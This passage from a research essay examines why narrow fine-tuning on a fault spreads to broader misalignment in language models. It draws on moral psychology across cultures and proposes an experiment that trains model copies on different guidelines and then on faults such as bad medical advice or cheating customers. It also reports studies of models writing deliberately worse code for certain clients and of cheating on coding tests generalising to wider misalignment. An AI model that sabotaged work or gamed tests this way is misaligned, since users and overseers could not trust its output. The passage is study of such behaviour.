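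Another reader thought that the irrelevant detail distracts the model, which wastes its reasoning on what Falun Gong might want from a to-do list. If distraction is the only cause, the code should get worse for any unexpected client. A fair test would use groups that are just as unusual but politically uncontroversial, such as a beekeeping club in Tasmania.

One result favours post-training over pretraining as the source of the biases. CrowdStrike found much the same biases, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's answers. Meta chose Llama's pretraining text, so a shortage of good Tibetan code in DeepSeek's pretraining data can't directly explain the smaller model's biases. The smaller model may have learned the association from R1's answers. To confirm this, CrowdStrike would need to show that the same Llama had no such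 bias before DeepSeek trained it.

The most useful missing comparison is with R1's base model. A base model can continue a file that starts with a comment naming the client, so researchers could give it the same tasks with and without a mention of Tibet. If its code were also worse when Tibet was mentioned, the association would probably come from pretraining text. If the difference appeared only in R1, it would come from something in post-training, though not necessarily the political part. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned a later DeepSeek base model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, on insecure code and found significant misalignment with one of two random seeds, but it didn't vary the client.

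Researchers could isolate the political part by testing a version of R1 retrained to answer political questions freely, but no such test seems to have been published. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment* found that R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not give the unusual answers on China, so testing that version may be an easier substitute. Running CrowdStrike's tasks on it and on a version that does give those answers would show whether insecure code for Tibet accompanies the political answers. If Amazon's version gave ordinary answers about Tibet but still wrote worse code for it, the two would be separate behaviours. The result would be harder to interpret if Amazon had only added instructions or filters, because the underlying model would then be the same.

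## Which wrongs go together in different human cultures

A fair test of the shaping claim requires sets of guidelines that prohibit different things, but the four constitutions that Del Pinal and colleagues compared mostly prohibited the same things. Researchers could look for bigger differences among human cultures. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied for decades which acts different peoples consider wrong, and whether people concerned about one kind of wrong are usually concerned about another. Their findings also bear on the pretraining view, because the same peoples wrote the text that models learn from.

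### Condemning, committing and describing

Two wrongs can go together because people condemn both, because the same people commit both, or because people describe both in the same words. These links don't always coincide. Nearly everyone condemns both shoplifting and torture, but few shoplifters torture anyone. English speakers use "dirty" for a kitchen, a joke and a corrupt police officer, but they don't assume that people with dirty kitchens are corrupt.

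Each explanation of emergent misalignment relies mainly on one of these links. In the toy network, preference training ties faults together because the guidelines condemn them all. The persona view depends on which faults the same character commits in the stories and news reports a model was trained on. Hoffman's variant relies on people using the same words for bad code and bad conduct. Most cross-cultural research measures condemnation, so it is good evidence about the guidelines a culture might write but only indirect evidence about how that culture's villains behave.

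### Averages and correlations

How strongly a culture condemns two acts on average doesn't show whether the people who condemn one also condemn the other. Suppose four people in each of two cultures rate, from 1 to 10, how wrong it is to insult a parent and to cheat in business.

| Person | Culture A: insult | Culture A: cheating | Culture B: insult | Culture B: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
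| 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The averages are identical. The correlation between the two ratings is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are person $i$'s ratings of the two acts, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. In culture A the top line is 8 and the bottom line is 10, so $r$ is 0.8, and people who are strict about insults are also strict about cheating. In culture B the top line is −8 and $r$ is −0.8, so people who are strict about one are lax about the other.

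Correlations between country averages can also differ from correlations within countries. Suppose a third culture, C, gives the same ratings as B with 4 subtracted from each. Its averages are 3 and 3, and the correlation among its people is still −0.8. A researcher who compared only the averages of B and C would conclude that strictness about parents goes with strictness about business, although the opposite is true within both cultures. Pooling all eight people also gives a positive correlation, about +0.31.

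A set of guidelines is more like one person's survey answers than a whole survey. It can prohibit two acts, but a single document can't show a correlation between them. On the simplest version of the post-training view, a culture's averages matter most, because they determine which acts its guidelines prohibit. The persona view depends more on correlations, because it concerns which traits occur together in a character.

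### Moral concerns in 19 nations

The most detailed evidence on correlations comes from *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023). WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists have usually studied. The paper builds on moral foundations theory, which holds that cultures construct different moralities from a few basic moral concerns that people everywhere can draw on. The researchers measured six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity.

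In their main study, 3,902 people in 19 nations, about 205 from each, rated how well statements such as "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" described them. The final questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each concern.

Older versions of the theory treated equality and proportionality as a single concern, fairness. Atari and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.21 between them, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In the Emirates, a person's views on equal incomes are therefore a fair guide to how much they care about merit, but in Belgium they are almost no guide.

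Chance explains some of this variation, but not most of it. With about 205 people per nation, chance alone would scatter the correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The actual standard deviation was 0.13, which leaves about 0.11 for real differences between nations. Unreliable measurement doesn't explain the gap between Belgium and the Emirates either. Random error weakens a correlation, and the usual correction is

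$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_E\,\rho_P}},$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_P$ are the reliabilities of the equality and proportionality scores, meaning the share of their variation that is not random error. With the published reliabilities, the correlation becomes 0.52 in the Emirates and −0.05 in Belgium, so the gap grows slightly.

The researchers also drew a network of the six concerns for each nation. Each link shows how closely two concerns go together after accounting for the other four, and an algorithm sorts the concerns into groups. They first applied the method to 262,629 Americans who had answered an older online questionnaire. Care and fairness formed one group, almost completely separate from loyalty, authority and purity. A sample of 515 Americans who answered a new set of questions showed a similar split, with proportionality on the same side as loyalty and authority.

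In 16 of the 19 other nations, all six concerns formed a single group. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, with care and equality in one group and everything else in the other. Peru grouped equality with purity. The exact count is uncertain, because the algorithm has to choose a whole number of groups and a second sample of 205 Peruvians might well produce just one. But the American division between caring for individuals and upholding the group is clearly not universal.

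The concern most strongly linked to the others also varied by nation. It was authority in 14 nations, loyalty in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Argentina, equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. Care was more strongly linked to the other concerns in nations culturally further from the United States, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 14 nations with a measure of cultural distance.

### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

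Every statement in the questionnaire is worded in favour of the concern it measures, so people who tend to agree with statements will score high on all six. Japan had the lowest average on five of the six concerns, and Egypt had the highest on five. Egyptians may really have stronger moral concerns of nearly every kind, but they may also be more inclined to choose the top of a scale.

This kind of habit can create correlations as well. Suppose two concerns are unrelated, each varies between people by an amount $v$, and a habit of agreeing adds the same number to a person's score on both. If that habit varies between people by $s$, the correlation between the scores is

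$$r=\frac{s}{v+s},$$

where $v$ and $s$ are variances. To produce the Emirati correlation of 0.47 by itself, the habit would have to account for 47% of the variation in each score, which seems a lot. It would need to account for only 21% to produce the average correlation. Some of the nations with a single group of concerns may therefore have that group partly because of how people answer questionnaires.

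The same statement may also mean different things in different places. The purity questions include a statement that people should treat the body like a temple, which might suggest chastity in one country and a healthy diet in another. Psychologists test for this by comparing two properties of each statement across countries. Its loading is how strongly answers track the underlying concern, and its intercept is the answer a person with a given level of concern typically chooses. Comparing averages between countries requires similar intercepts, while comparing correlations depends mainly on similar loadings.

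Atari and colleagues allowed up to 25% of values not to match across nations. For purity, 39.5% of the intercepts failed to match, so they advise caution in comparing average purity scores. Loyalty only just passed, at 24.6%. All the loadings matched except 2.6% of those for purity. Their evidence is therefore sounder on how concerns vary together, which matters more here, than on which nation cares most about purity.

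Researchers still disagree about whether the older five-concern questionnaire works across cultures. According to Atari and colleagues, a 2020 study of its short form in 27 countries found that scores could not be meaningfully compared between countries. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested the short form in 30 Western and non-Western societies and found that the model was stable across them. The findings may differ partly because one study applied a stricter standard than the other, since the same five concerns can be recognisable everywhere without the scores being comparable. Atari and colleagues also point out that the five-concern model fitted poorly even in studies of single countries.

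PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that the new questionnaire's samples include only people educated enough to complete a survey online, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Statistics can't fix this, and earlier interviews in Brazil and the United States suggest that it could hide much of the variation.

### Widows, flags and dead chickens

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller's 1987 interview study grew out of a dispute over whether morality is always about harm. According to a later edition, *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012), they interviewed adults and children from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in India, and from Jewish and Christian families in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago. They asked about food, clothing and the roles of men and women as well as about harm and injustice. The Indian groups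 treated rules about all of these as universal moral obligations, whereas the Americans regarded some of the rules as local conventions.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues objected that the stories meant different things in the two places. One story was about a widow who eats fish, which seems harmless to an American. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish arouses sexual desire and that a widow who acted on it would offend her dead husband's spirit. Both groups might agree that hurting a spouse is wrong and disagree only about what hurts one. Turiel's group also doubted the interview method, because their own studies had found Americans treating many more rules as conventions than these interviews had.

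If Turiel is right, a rule against widows eating fish belongs with rules against cruelty only for someone who believes the meal offends a spirit. Preference pairs could teach a model to condemn the meal without teaching it that belief. On the pretraining view, the rule would then stay isolated, like the rule against mentioning the moon in the scrambled guidelines, whereas on the post-training view the prohibition alone might be enough to link the meal with cruelty.

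Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to meet both objections by inventing stories in which someone does something offensive in private and nobody gets hurt. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. For comparison, they included a story in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him.

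They interviewed 360 people in the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre and in Philadelphia, with 30 in each of 12 groups defined by city, social class and age. One question was whether an act would still be wrong in a country where people often did it. The table shows how often adults said yes.

| Group | Pushing a child off a swing | Harmless offences |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer adults | 83% | 70% |
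| Recife, students | 50% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer adults | 87% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 60% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, poorer adults | 87% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 67% | 14% |

Philadelphia's students condemned the harmful act 53 percentage points more often than the harmless ones, while Recife's poorer adults condemned it only 13 points more often. Differences in perceived harm are unlikely to explain this, because the adult groups didn't differ significantly in how often they thought someone in the offensive stories had been harmed. When Haidt and colleagues counted only cases that the participant had called both harmless and upsetting, the students condemned 10% of them and the poorer Recife adults 76%.

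Haidt writes on a personal web page that the variation between social classes within a nation was much greater than the variation between Brazil and the United States. Among students, the largest gap between cities was 15 points, but the gap between students and poorer adults was at least 35 points in every city. A survey that reached only educated people would have missed most of the disagreement, so the limitation in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* is serious. Because of these class differences, "Brazilian guidelines" would also depend heavily on which Brazilians wrote them.

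The groups also gave different reasons for their judgements. The Philadelphia students referred to harm, rights or freedom in 59% of their explanations, and the poorer Recife adults did so in 15%. The Recife adults more often mentioned duty and respect, or restated the rule. This suggests that the groups differ in how they describe wrongs as well as in which acts they condemn. Text by the Recife adults would more often use the same moral vocabulary for misusing a flag and breaking a promise than text by the Philadelphia students.

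Haidt and colleagues also argued that condemnation is tied more closely to personal discomfort in some groups and to perceived harm in others. In the seven groups that usually condemned the harmless acts, people's answers about whether an act was universally wrong matched their answers about whether it bothered them 70% of the time, and their answers about whether anyone was hurt only 56% of the time. In the four permissive groups, the match was 55% for being bothered and 66% for harm.

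These percentages depend on how common each answer was. If two yes-or-no answers are unrelated, with yes rates $p$ and $q$, they will still agree at the rate

$$P(\text{agree})=pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

In the seven condemning groups, people judged the acts universally wrong about 76% of the time, said they would be bothered about 67% of the time and named someone who might be hurt about 40% of the time. If these answers were unrelated, judgements of wrongness would still agree with being bothered about 59% of the time and with perceived harm about 45% of the time. Observed agreement was about 11 points above chance in both cases. The same rough calculation gives eight or nine points for both comparisons in the permissive groups. So the study shows that groups differ greatly in how often they condemn harmless offences, but this comparison doesn't show that being bothered by an act is more closely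 linked to condemning it in one group than another.

### Bribery and divorce

The World Values Survey and its European counterpart have asked people in dozens of countries whether acts such as bribery, tax fraud, divorce and abortion are ever justifiable. Researchers who use factor analysis to find groups of questions that people answer alike commonly separate dishonest or illegal acts from personal and sexual ones. Marozzi (2021) built an index for each group of acts from European data on 47 countries and regions, and found that Sweden, the Netherlands and Finland were the most permissive about personal and sexual behaviour.

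A ranking like Marozzi's compares averages, but the grouping behind it is based on correlations. It suggests that excusing bribery predicts excusing tax fraud better than it predicts approving of divorce. Suppose a conservative developer's guidelines prohibit recommending either bribery or divorce. If joint prohibition is enough to link them, training the model to recommend bribes should also make it more willing to recommend divorce. If the model relies on links from its pretraining text, and those resemble people's attitudes, the same training should increase its willingness to recommend tax fraud much more than its willingness to recommend divorce.

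The groups of acts may not be the same everywhere, however. *Can we compare attitudes towards crime around the world?* describes the first test of whether a version of the scale with three groups of acts works the same way across countries, using data from 44 countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Researchers who had previously compared countries on that version had assumed that it did.

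Moral attitudes may also vary within a country for different reasons than they vary between countries. *What Kinds of Value Motives* considers whether people's moral attitudes depend on the values their culture prescribes as well as on their own. One person may condemn divorce out of personal conviction, and another because everyone nearby does. Both would give the same answer in a survey, but they would probably write different things about a divorced friend.

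### What cultures share

Some moral judgements vary much less. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' possessions. Every moral judgement they found about these behaviours was positive. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region of the world.

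Older research has similar findings. In a supplement, Curry and colleagues list a study that found broad agreement in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia about how far people should tolerate various antisocial acts and how severely officials should punish them. They also list an analysis in which loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies.

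These findings show agreement only on average. A society can admire both bravery and respect for property while its bravest members steal cattle. Curry and colleagues' results are also compatible with cultures ranking the seven behaviours differently when they conflict, as when helping a cousin means cheating a stranger. But the results suggest that guidelines taken from real cultures will mostly agree on what is good, and that no human culture permits theft while forbidding people to round numbers.

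The best evidence that different languages describe things in similar ways comes from the psychologist Charles Osgood, who had people rate words on scales between opposites such as good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. A good-to-bad dimension usually accounted for more of the variation in ratings than any other. By the 1970s, Osgood and colleagues had found this dimension, along with ones for strength and activity, in more than twenty language communities. If speakers everywhere use one general scale of goodness for food, weather, neighbours and crimes, a model trained on almost any language could learn a general direction for badness. This would fit Yudkowsky's idea of a "central good-evil discriminator". Osgood's finding is weaker evidence about which wrongs lie close together, because theft and blasphemy can both be bad without being similar in any other respect.

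The closest evidence on committing wrongs comes from research on what psychologists call the dark factor of personality. In 2018, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed that traits such as egoism, spitefulness, sadism and psychopathy share a common core, which they described as a tendency to pursue one's own advantage at others' expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. People who score high on one of these traits usually score high on the others. Under the persona view, a character who deceives novice programmers would similarly tend to have other bad traits. Zettler and colleagues later compared average scores in 183 countries, using answers from about 1.8 million people, and found higher averages where corruption, inequality, poverty and violence had been more common.

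That comparison is again between averages, and a country could have a high average even if its spiteful people were no more egoistic than spiteful people elsewhere. The questionnaires also record what people say about themselves rather than what they do. Most of the questions are about selfishness and cruelty, so researchers using them would miss a culture in which disrespect for elders or breaking a food taboo went along with those traits.

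### What this implies for models

To the extent that wrongs are linked in the same way across cultures, models should learn similar associations between harms from pretraining, whatever language or culture the text comes from. A model trained on American guidelines and one trained on Confucian guidelines would then misbehave in similar ways, because both had learned from people who describe selfishness and cruelty as parts of one bad character.

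The links that vary are more useful for an experiment, since they supply guidelines that really differ. Unfortunately, they also appear in pretraining text. The persona view can include them by letting characters belong to cultures:

$$P(k\mid j)=\sum_g P(g\mid j)\,P(k\mid j,g),$$

where $P(k\mid j)$ is the chance that a character who commits fault $j$ also commits fault $k$, $g$ is a culture, and $P(g\mid j)$ is the probability that the character comes from it. Post-training on Confucian guidelines could raise the weight on Confucian characters. The model would then show a Confucian pattern of misbehaviour, although every link in that pattern came from its pretraining text. A post-training view in which the prohibitions create the links would predict much the same result.

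We therefore can't decide between the two views from human evidence alone. It can show which cultures differ enough to be worth comparing, but a model is more likely to have already learned the more familiar cultural patterns.

Prompts for ordinary assistants rarely say which culture a character belongs to. Under the formula, the model then has to average over cultures, and the result may match none of them. In the earlier example, people who condemned insults tended to be lax about cheating within both culture B and culture C, but when the two cultures were pooled, they tended to be stricter about it. Language gives some clue to culture, so the pooling is unlikely to be complete, but English text comes from many places.

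Cultures may also share a basic idea of what makes an act wrong but disagree about the facts. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) outlines dyadic morality theory, which holds that people see a moral wrong wherever an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. Cultures differ over who counts as an agent or a victim, and over what causes damage. For example, an unborn child or a dead husband's spirit may count as a victim in one culture but not in another. If this is right, a model could learn a single link between wrongdoing and harm from all its training text, and guidelines would change the pattern of misbehaviour only if they changed who the model treats as a victim.

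### Tests on language models

Researchers can measure whether pretraining text has taught models about cultural differences. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with survey answers about 19 acts in 55 countries, from the World Values Survey, and eight moral questions in 39 countries, from Pew. The models date from 2020 to 2025, so they are well behind current ones. Each model had to recall a country's norms about an act, reason about whether people there would accept it, and give a score between −1 and 1. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to sentences that called the act right or wrong in that country.

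Claude 3 Opus did best on the World Values Survey, with a correlation of 0.90 between its scores and the survey averages, and GPT-4o reached 0.89. Across all the models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. Every model matched the survey more closely when it gave a score after reasoning than when its score was calculated from sentence probabilities. Mohammadi and colleagues review much earlier tests of GPT-3 on the same survey, which found correlations of only about 0.35 to 0.41.

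A correlation of 0.90 may overstate how much the models know about cultural differences, because it covers every combination of country and act, and some acts are much less acceptable than others almost everywhere. If differences between acts accounted for 64% of the variation in the survey, a model that gave every country the same answer about each act could still reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.64}$, or 0.8. To isolate knowledge of cultural differences, researchers would have to compare countries on one act at a time, or subtract the world average for each act first.

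The gap between regions is also hard to interpret. Mohammadi and colleagues counted "don't know" and refusals to answer as zero, the middle of the scale. If these responses are more common in some countries, the survey averages there will be less accurate, and a model that predicted the local norms perfectly would seem wrong.

If the gap is real, either pretraining or alignment could have caused it. Varshney and colleagues write that the root cause of models' bias towards dominant cultures is alignment "as much as, or more than pre-training", but their position paper cites earlier work for this claim and doesn't test it. Some of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues review instead point to pretraining. One found that pretraining text shapes models' moral leanings, and another found that models matched a culture's survey answers better after pretraining aimed at that culture. The 20 models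 in *EvalMORAAL* are finished assistants, so running the sentence-probability test on their base models would help show at which stage the gap begins.

People and models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases in English to people and to seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. For everyday wrongs, the people and models also chose from ten principles, such as harm, justice and keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of choices by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one.

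The overlap averaged 0.69 among the three leading models, 0.42 among people and 0.35 between people and models. Models therefore differ from people only somewhat more than people differ from one another. More strikingly, the three models give much the same reasons even though their companies have different guidelines, perhaps because they share pretraining text or because their post-training differs less than the companies' published principles suggest. Machidon and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

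None of these studies tests whether models have learned which concerns go together in which culture. *EvalMORAAL* compares averages, and a model could reproduce every average in the survey while getting every correlation wrong. For a more direct test, researchers could have a model answer the questionnaire of Atari and colleagues as several hundred invented Belgians and as many invented Emiratis, then check whether its answers reproduce the gap between −0.04 and 0.47 in the correlation between equality and proportionality. A base model could take the test by continuing partly completed questionnaires, and researchers could repeat it after each stage of post-training. If the base model already showed the gap, training on guidelines written in either country would start from links the model had learned from text.

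## How to test the post-training view

An experiment can separate the effect of guidelines from the effect of text, which surveys of human cultures can't do. Researchers would make several copies of one base model, so that all of them start from the same text. They would give each copy the same amount of preference training on a different set of guidelines, then train the same fault into every copy. If guidelines determine which faults go together, the copies should differ in the other faults they develop.

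In the closest existing experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about their intended values. One set of documents explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for cheap, accessible things, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper options in fields such as art and transport, while the other took more pro-American political positions.

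So training before the narrow stage can determine which other behaviours the narrow training spreads to. But the documents stated the link explicitly, and a preference for cream cheese is not a fault. The post-training view is the stronger claim that a model links two faults simply because its developers penalised both. To test it, researchers have to exclude from the training data any statement that two rules belong together.

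Training also seems to create new links more easily than it breaks old ones. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on coding tests as acceptable. The model came to describe such cheating favourably, but once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without the documents. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable while it learned to cheat did prevent the wider misalignment, as Anthropic researchers had found before. Other documents linked cheating to consequentialist ethics, which the model hadn't previously associated with it. After training on these and learning to cheat, the model gave more consequentialist answers. An experiment on guidelines should therefore concentrate on faults that pretraining text doesn't already link.

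### Preparing the copies

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is a good base model because Ettinger and colleagues documented every stage of its training. Researchers should start from the end of the main pretraining run, before the data mix that contains instructions. Ai2 (2026), which also made Olmo 3, has since released Olmo Hybrid, which matches Olmo 3 on a general knowledge test after training on 49% fewer tokens. Olmo Hybrid is a riskier choice because it replaces some of the usual attention layers with recurrent ones. Qwen3.8 27B has a similar mixture of layers, and harmful training barely changed it in the tests by Domingues and colleagues.

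Every copy then needs the same instruction training, with requests about harm removed, so that it can answer questions without first learning a standard assistant's morals.

For the preference stage, the simplest way to keep the copies comparable is to give them the same texts and change only the labels. Suppose one copy's guidelines forbid mentioning the moon and another's permit it. Both train on the same pairs of answers, one of which mentions the moon. In the copy that forbids it, the answer without the moon always wins. In the copy that permits it, each pair appears equally often with either answer marked as better. With the DPO loss from earlier, and $m=g(y_1)-g(y_2)$ for the two answers, such a pair contributes

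$$-\log\sigma(\beta m)-\log\sigma(-\beta m),$$

which is smallest at $m=0$, where the model started. The permissive copy therefore keeps roughly its original tendency to mention the moon, although it has trained on exactly the same sentences. Balanced labels matter even more for real wrongs. If a copy's guidelines permit cheating customers and its developers always mark the cheating answer as better, they may cause emergent misalignment before the experiment has begun.

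Maiya and colleagues provide working settings for the rest of this stage, including a $\beta$ of 0.1. They also add a small term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) explains that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. This happens particularly when the two answers differ in only a few words, as they often would in pairs about the moon. The extra term should apply only to general pairs that have the same labels in every copy, because on balanced pairs it would train the permissive copy to imitate cheating.

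This experiment must leave out one part of Maiya and colleagues' recipe. After DPO, they had each model write about its own character and converse with itself, then trained it on 12,000 of these transcripts so that it would learn details beyond its constitution. Those details could only come from what the model already associated with such a character, which is the influence this experiment is meant to hold constant.

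Before training any fault into the copies, researchers must check that each one learned its rules. A project at the research programme MATS split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, then probed models with long adversarial conversations. The same approach would work for a list of 20 rules. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between principles. Similar requests could show whether two copies disagree where their guidelines do. Asking the copies what they believe isn't enough, because Jose and Stastny's model endorsed its new belief but still generalised as if it didn't hold that belief.

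### Five kinds of guidelines

The experiment needs five kinds of guidelines, three of them in two versions:

- A standard assistant constitution, which should reproduce the familiar cluster.
- Two sets that follow moral groupings from different cultures. One centres on care and individual choice, and the other also treats loyalty, authority and purity as serious matters.
- Scrambled guidelines, in two versions that swap which acts they forbid.
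- The standard constitution with one arbitrary taboo added, again in two versions.
- A helpful-only control, which trains on the same moral texts with balanced labels.

The cultural pair is the most natural comparison, and each set must forbid something the other permits. The individual-centred set might forbid helping a family to override an adult's choice of spouse, while the duty-centred set might forbid encouraging people to belittle their parents. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) built an internal direction by contrasting care with authority, and comparing the copies along such a direction could show whether training has moved them apart. A direction that contrasts care with neutral text would measure only how much an answer concerns care, which may be the same for both copies.

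But the cultural pair can't settle the question by itself. Training a copy to respect parents and sacred objects may select a familiar pious character, and any unusual faults may then be those of hypocrites in novels. Scrambled guidelines remove most of this ambiguity because no familiar character follows them. That unfamiliarity is also a reason to expect messy results, since Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a moral outlook with little support in pretraining may generalise unpredictably.

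Here are a few sample rules for three of the sets.

| Duty-centred | Scrambled, version A | Standard with a taboo |
|---|---|---|
| Do not give medical advice that could injure the user. | Do not give medical advice that could injure the user. | Do not give medical advice that could injure the user. |
| Do not encourage anyone to belittle their parents. | Do not encourage anyone to belittle their parents. | Do not help anyone cheat a customer. |
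| Do not make jokes about graves or sacred objects. | Do not mention the moon. | Do not insult the user. |
| Do not advise anyone to abandon their group in difficulty. | Helping a user cheat customers is acceptable. | Do not write the word "kettle". |
| Do not help anyone cheat a customer. | Rounding numbers is acceptable. | |

Version B of the scrambled guidelines keeps the medical rule but forbids cheating customers and rounding numbers, and permits belittling parents and mentioning the moon. Each version forbids one recognised wrong and one innocent habit that the other allows. The rules are given without explanations. Li and colleagues found that explanations help models to generalise from rules, but the model would also learn from an explanation which rules are alike.

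The scrambled lists of rules should also not match any groupings of moral concerns the base model already has. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found internal directions for different moral concerns in Olmo 2 models. The directions carried over from short statements to stories about dilemmas, but classifiers built on them did not. Researchers could measure the angles between such directions in the base model and discard any scrambled list that groups concerns separated by small angles.

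### The forbidden word

In February 2025, Mowshowitz proposed a test that uses an arbitrary taboo. Developers would tell a model throughout post-training that "Shibboleth" is a curse word it must never use. They would then train it on insecure code and see whether it started "saying Shibboleth a lot". No villain in fiction is known for that word, so if the model started using it, this would be hard to explain as imitation of a character learned from text.

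The proposal needs a few changes. Calling the word a curse gives it a familiar meaning, and a model that became generally rude might use it because rude characters curse. Preference pairs can instead penalise the word without a stated reason. The model must also be likely to use the word before training. Almost no answer about cooking or history contains "shibboleth", so a test could easily find a rate of zero both before and after the fault. "Kettle" is better, with questions about making tea or furnishing a kitchen.

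*Don't Say It!* (2026) shows how to score compliance with such a ban. It had models describe a target word while avoiding a list of related words, as in the party game Taboo. When the models didn't know which words were on the list, only 24.7% to 34.0% of their descriptions complied, which gives a baseline for how often the words come up naturally. One reasoning model that knew the list never used the exact words but still used altered forms of them. A scoring script should therefore count "kettles" as a violation when "kettle" is banned.

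Fine-tuning on bad advice might also change how often a model writes about kitchens, and so how often it uses the word "kettle". To control for this, the test uses two versions, one forbidding "kettle" and the other "ladder", and neither word appears in the fine-tuning data. If bad medical advice makes the copy trained not to say "kettle" use that word more often without changing its use of "ladder", and does the reverse in the other copy, a general change of subject can't explain the result.

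### Training one fault at a time

Researchers then duplicate each copy several times and train each duplicate on a single fault, such as giving bad medical advice, cheating customers or belittling parents. They should also train some duplicates on the innocent habits, such as mentioning the moon. If this makes a duplicate cheat customers, but only when its guidelines had forbidden both the habit and cheating, the link is very unlikely to come from pretraining text such as novels.

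For every faulty dataset, researchers need a matched benign one with the same questions but sound answers of the same length. Length matters because longer sound answers can give a false impression of immunity to retraining, as Rao and colleagues found. All the datasets should use ordinary questions and prose answers, so that differences in format don't create clusters of their own.

Researchers should also compare the copies when they have learned the fault equally well. A copy whose guidelines firmly condemned bad medical advice might need more steps to learn to give it. Zhang and colleagues argue that many comparisons between datasets overlook training settings such as the learning rate, and they examine whether misalignment tracks how well a model has learned the narrow data. Researchers can save checkpoints and compare copies at the same loss on unseen examples of the trained fault,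 as well as after the same number of steps.

### The transfer matrix and the contrast

For guidelines $g$, trained fault $i$ and measured fault $j$, the entry in the transfer matrix is

$$T(g,i,j)=r_j(g,i)-r_j(g,i_0),$$

where $r_j(g,i)$ is the rate of fault $j$ after training on fault $i$, and $r_j(g,i_0)$ is its rate after the matched benign training. Each set of guidelines has its own matrix.

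Comparing single entries between matrices can mislead, because one copy may simply be easier to corrupt than another. The quantity to test is a difference between differences:

$$D=[T(A,i,a)-T(A,i,b)]-[T(B,i,a)-T(B,i,b)].$$

Only guidelines $A$ forbid fault $a$, and only guidelines $B$ forbid fault $b$. Both forbid the trained fault $i$. If only $A$ forbade $i$, training on $i$ would break a rule in one copy but not in the other, and $D$ would mix that difference with the one we want to measure.

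With the scrambled guidelines, $i$ could be bad medical advice, $a$ belittling parents and $b$ cheating customers. The rates below are invented.

| Guidelines and measured fault | After bad medical advice | After sound medical advice | $T$, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, belittling parents (forbidden) | 14% | 2% | 12 |
| A, cheating customers (permitted) | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| B, belittling parents (permitted) | 16% | 10% | 6 |
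| B, cheating customers (forbidden) | 13% | 2% | 11 |

Here $D=(12-5)-(6-11)=12$ percentage points. The researchers should calculate a second $D$ from the same models for mentioning the moon and rounding numbers.

To see what the subtraction removes, suppose each entry is a sum of three parts:

$$T(g,i,j)=s_g+c_{ij}+e\,F(g,j),$$

where $s_g$ is how easily a copy with guidelines $g$ goes wrong in general, $c_{ij}$ is the link between $i$ and $j$ inherited from pretraining, and $F(g,j)$ is 1 if $g$ forbids $j$ and 0 otherwise. The number $e$ is the extra spread that comes from forbidding a fault. Substituting this into $D$ cancels $s_g$ and $c_{ij}$ and leaves $2e$.

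Real models may not be so obliging. If general susceptibility multiplies the inherited link instead of adding to it, the result is

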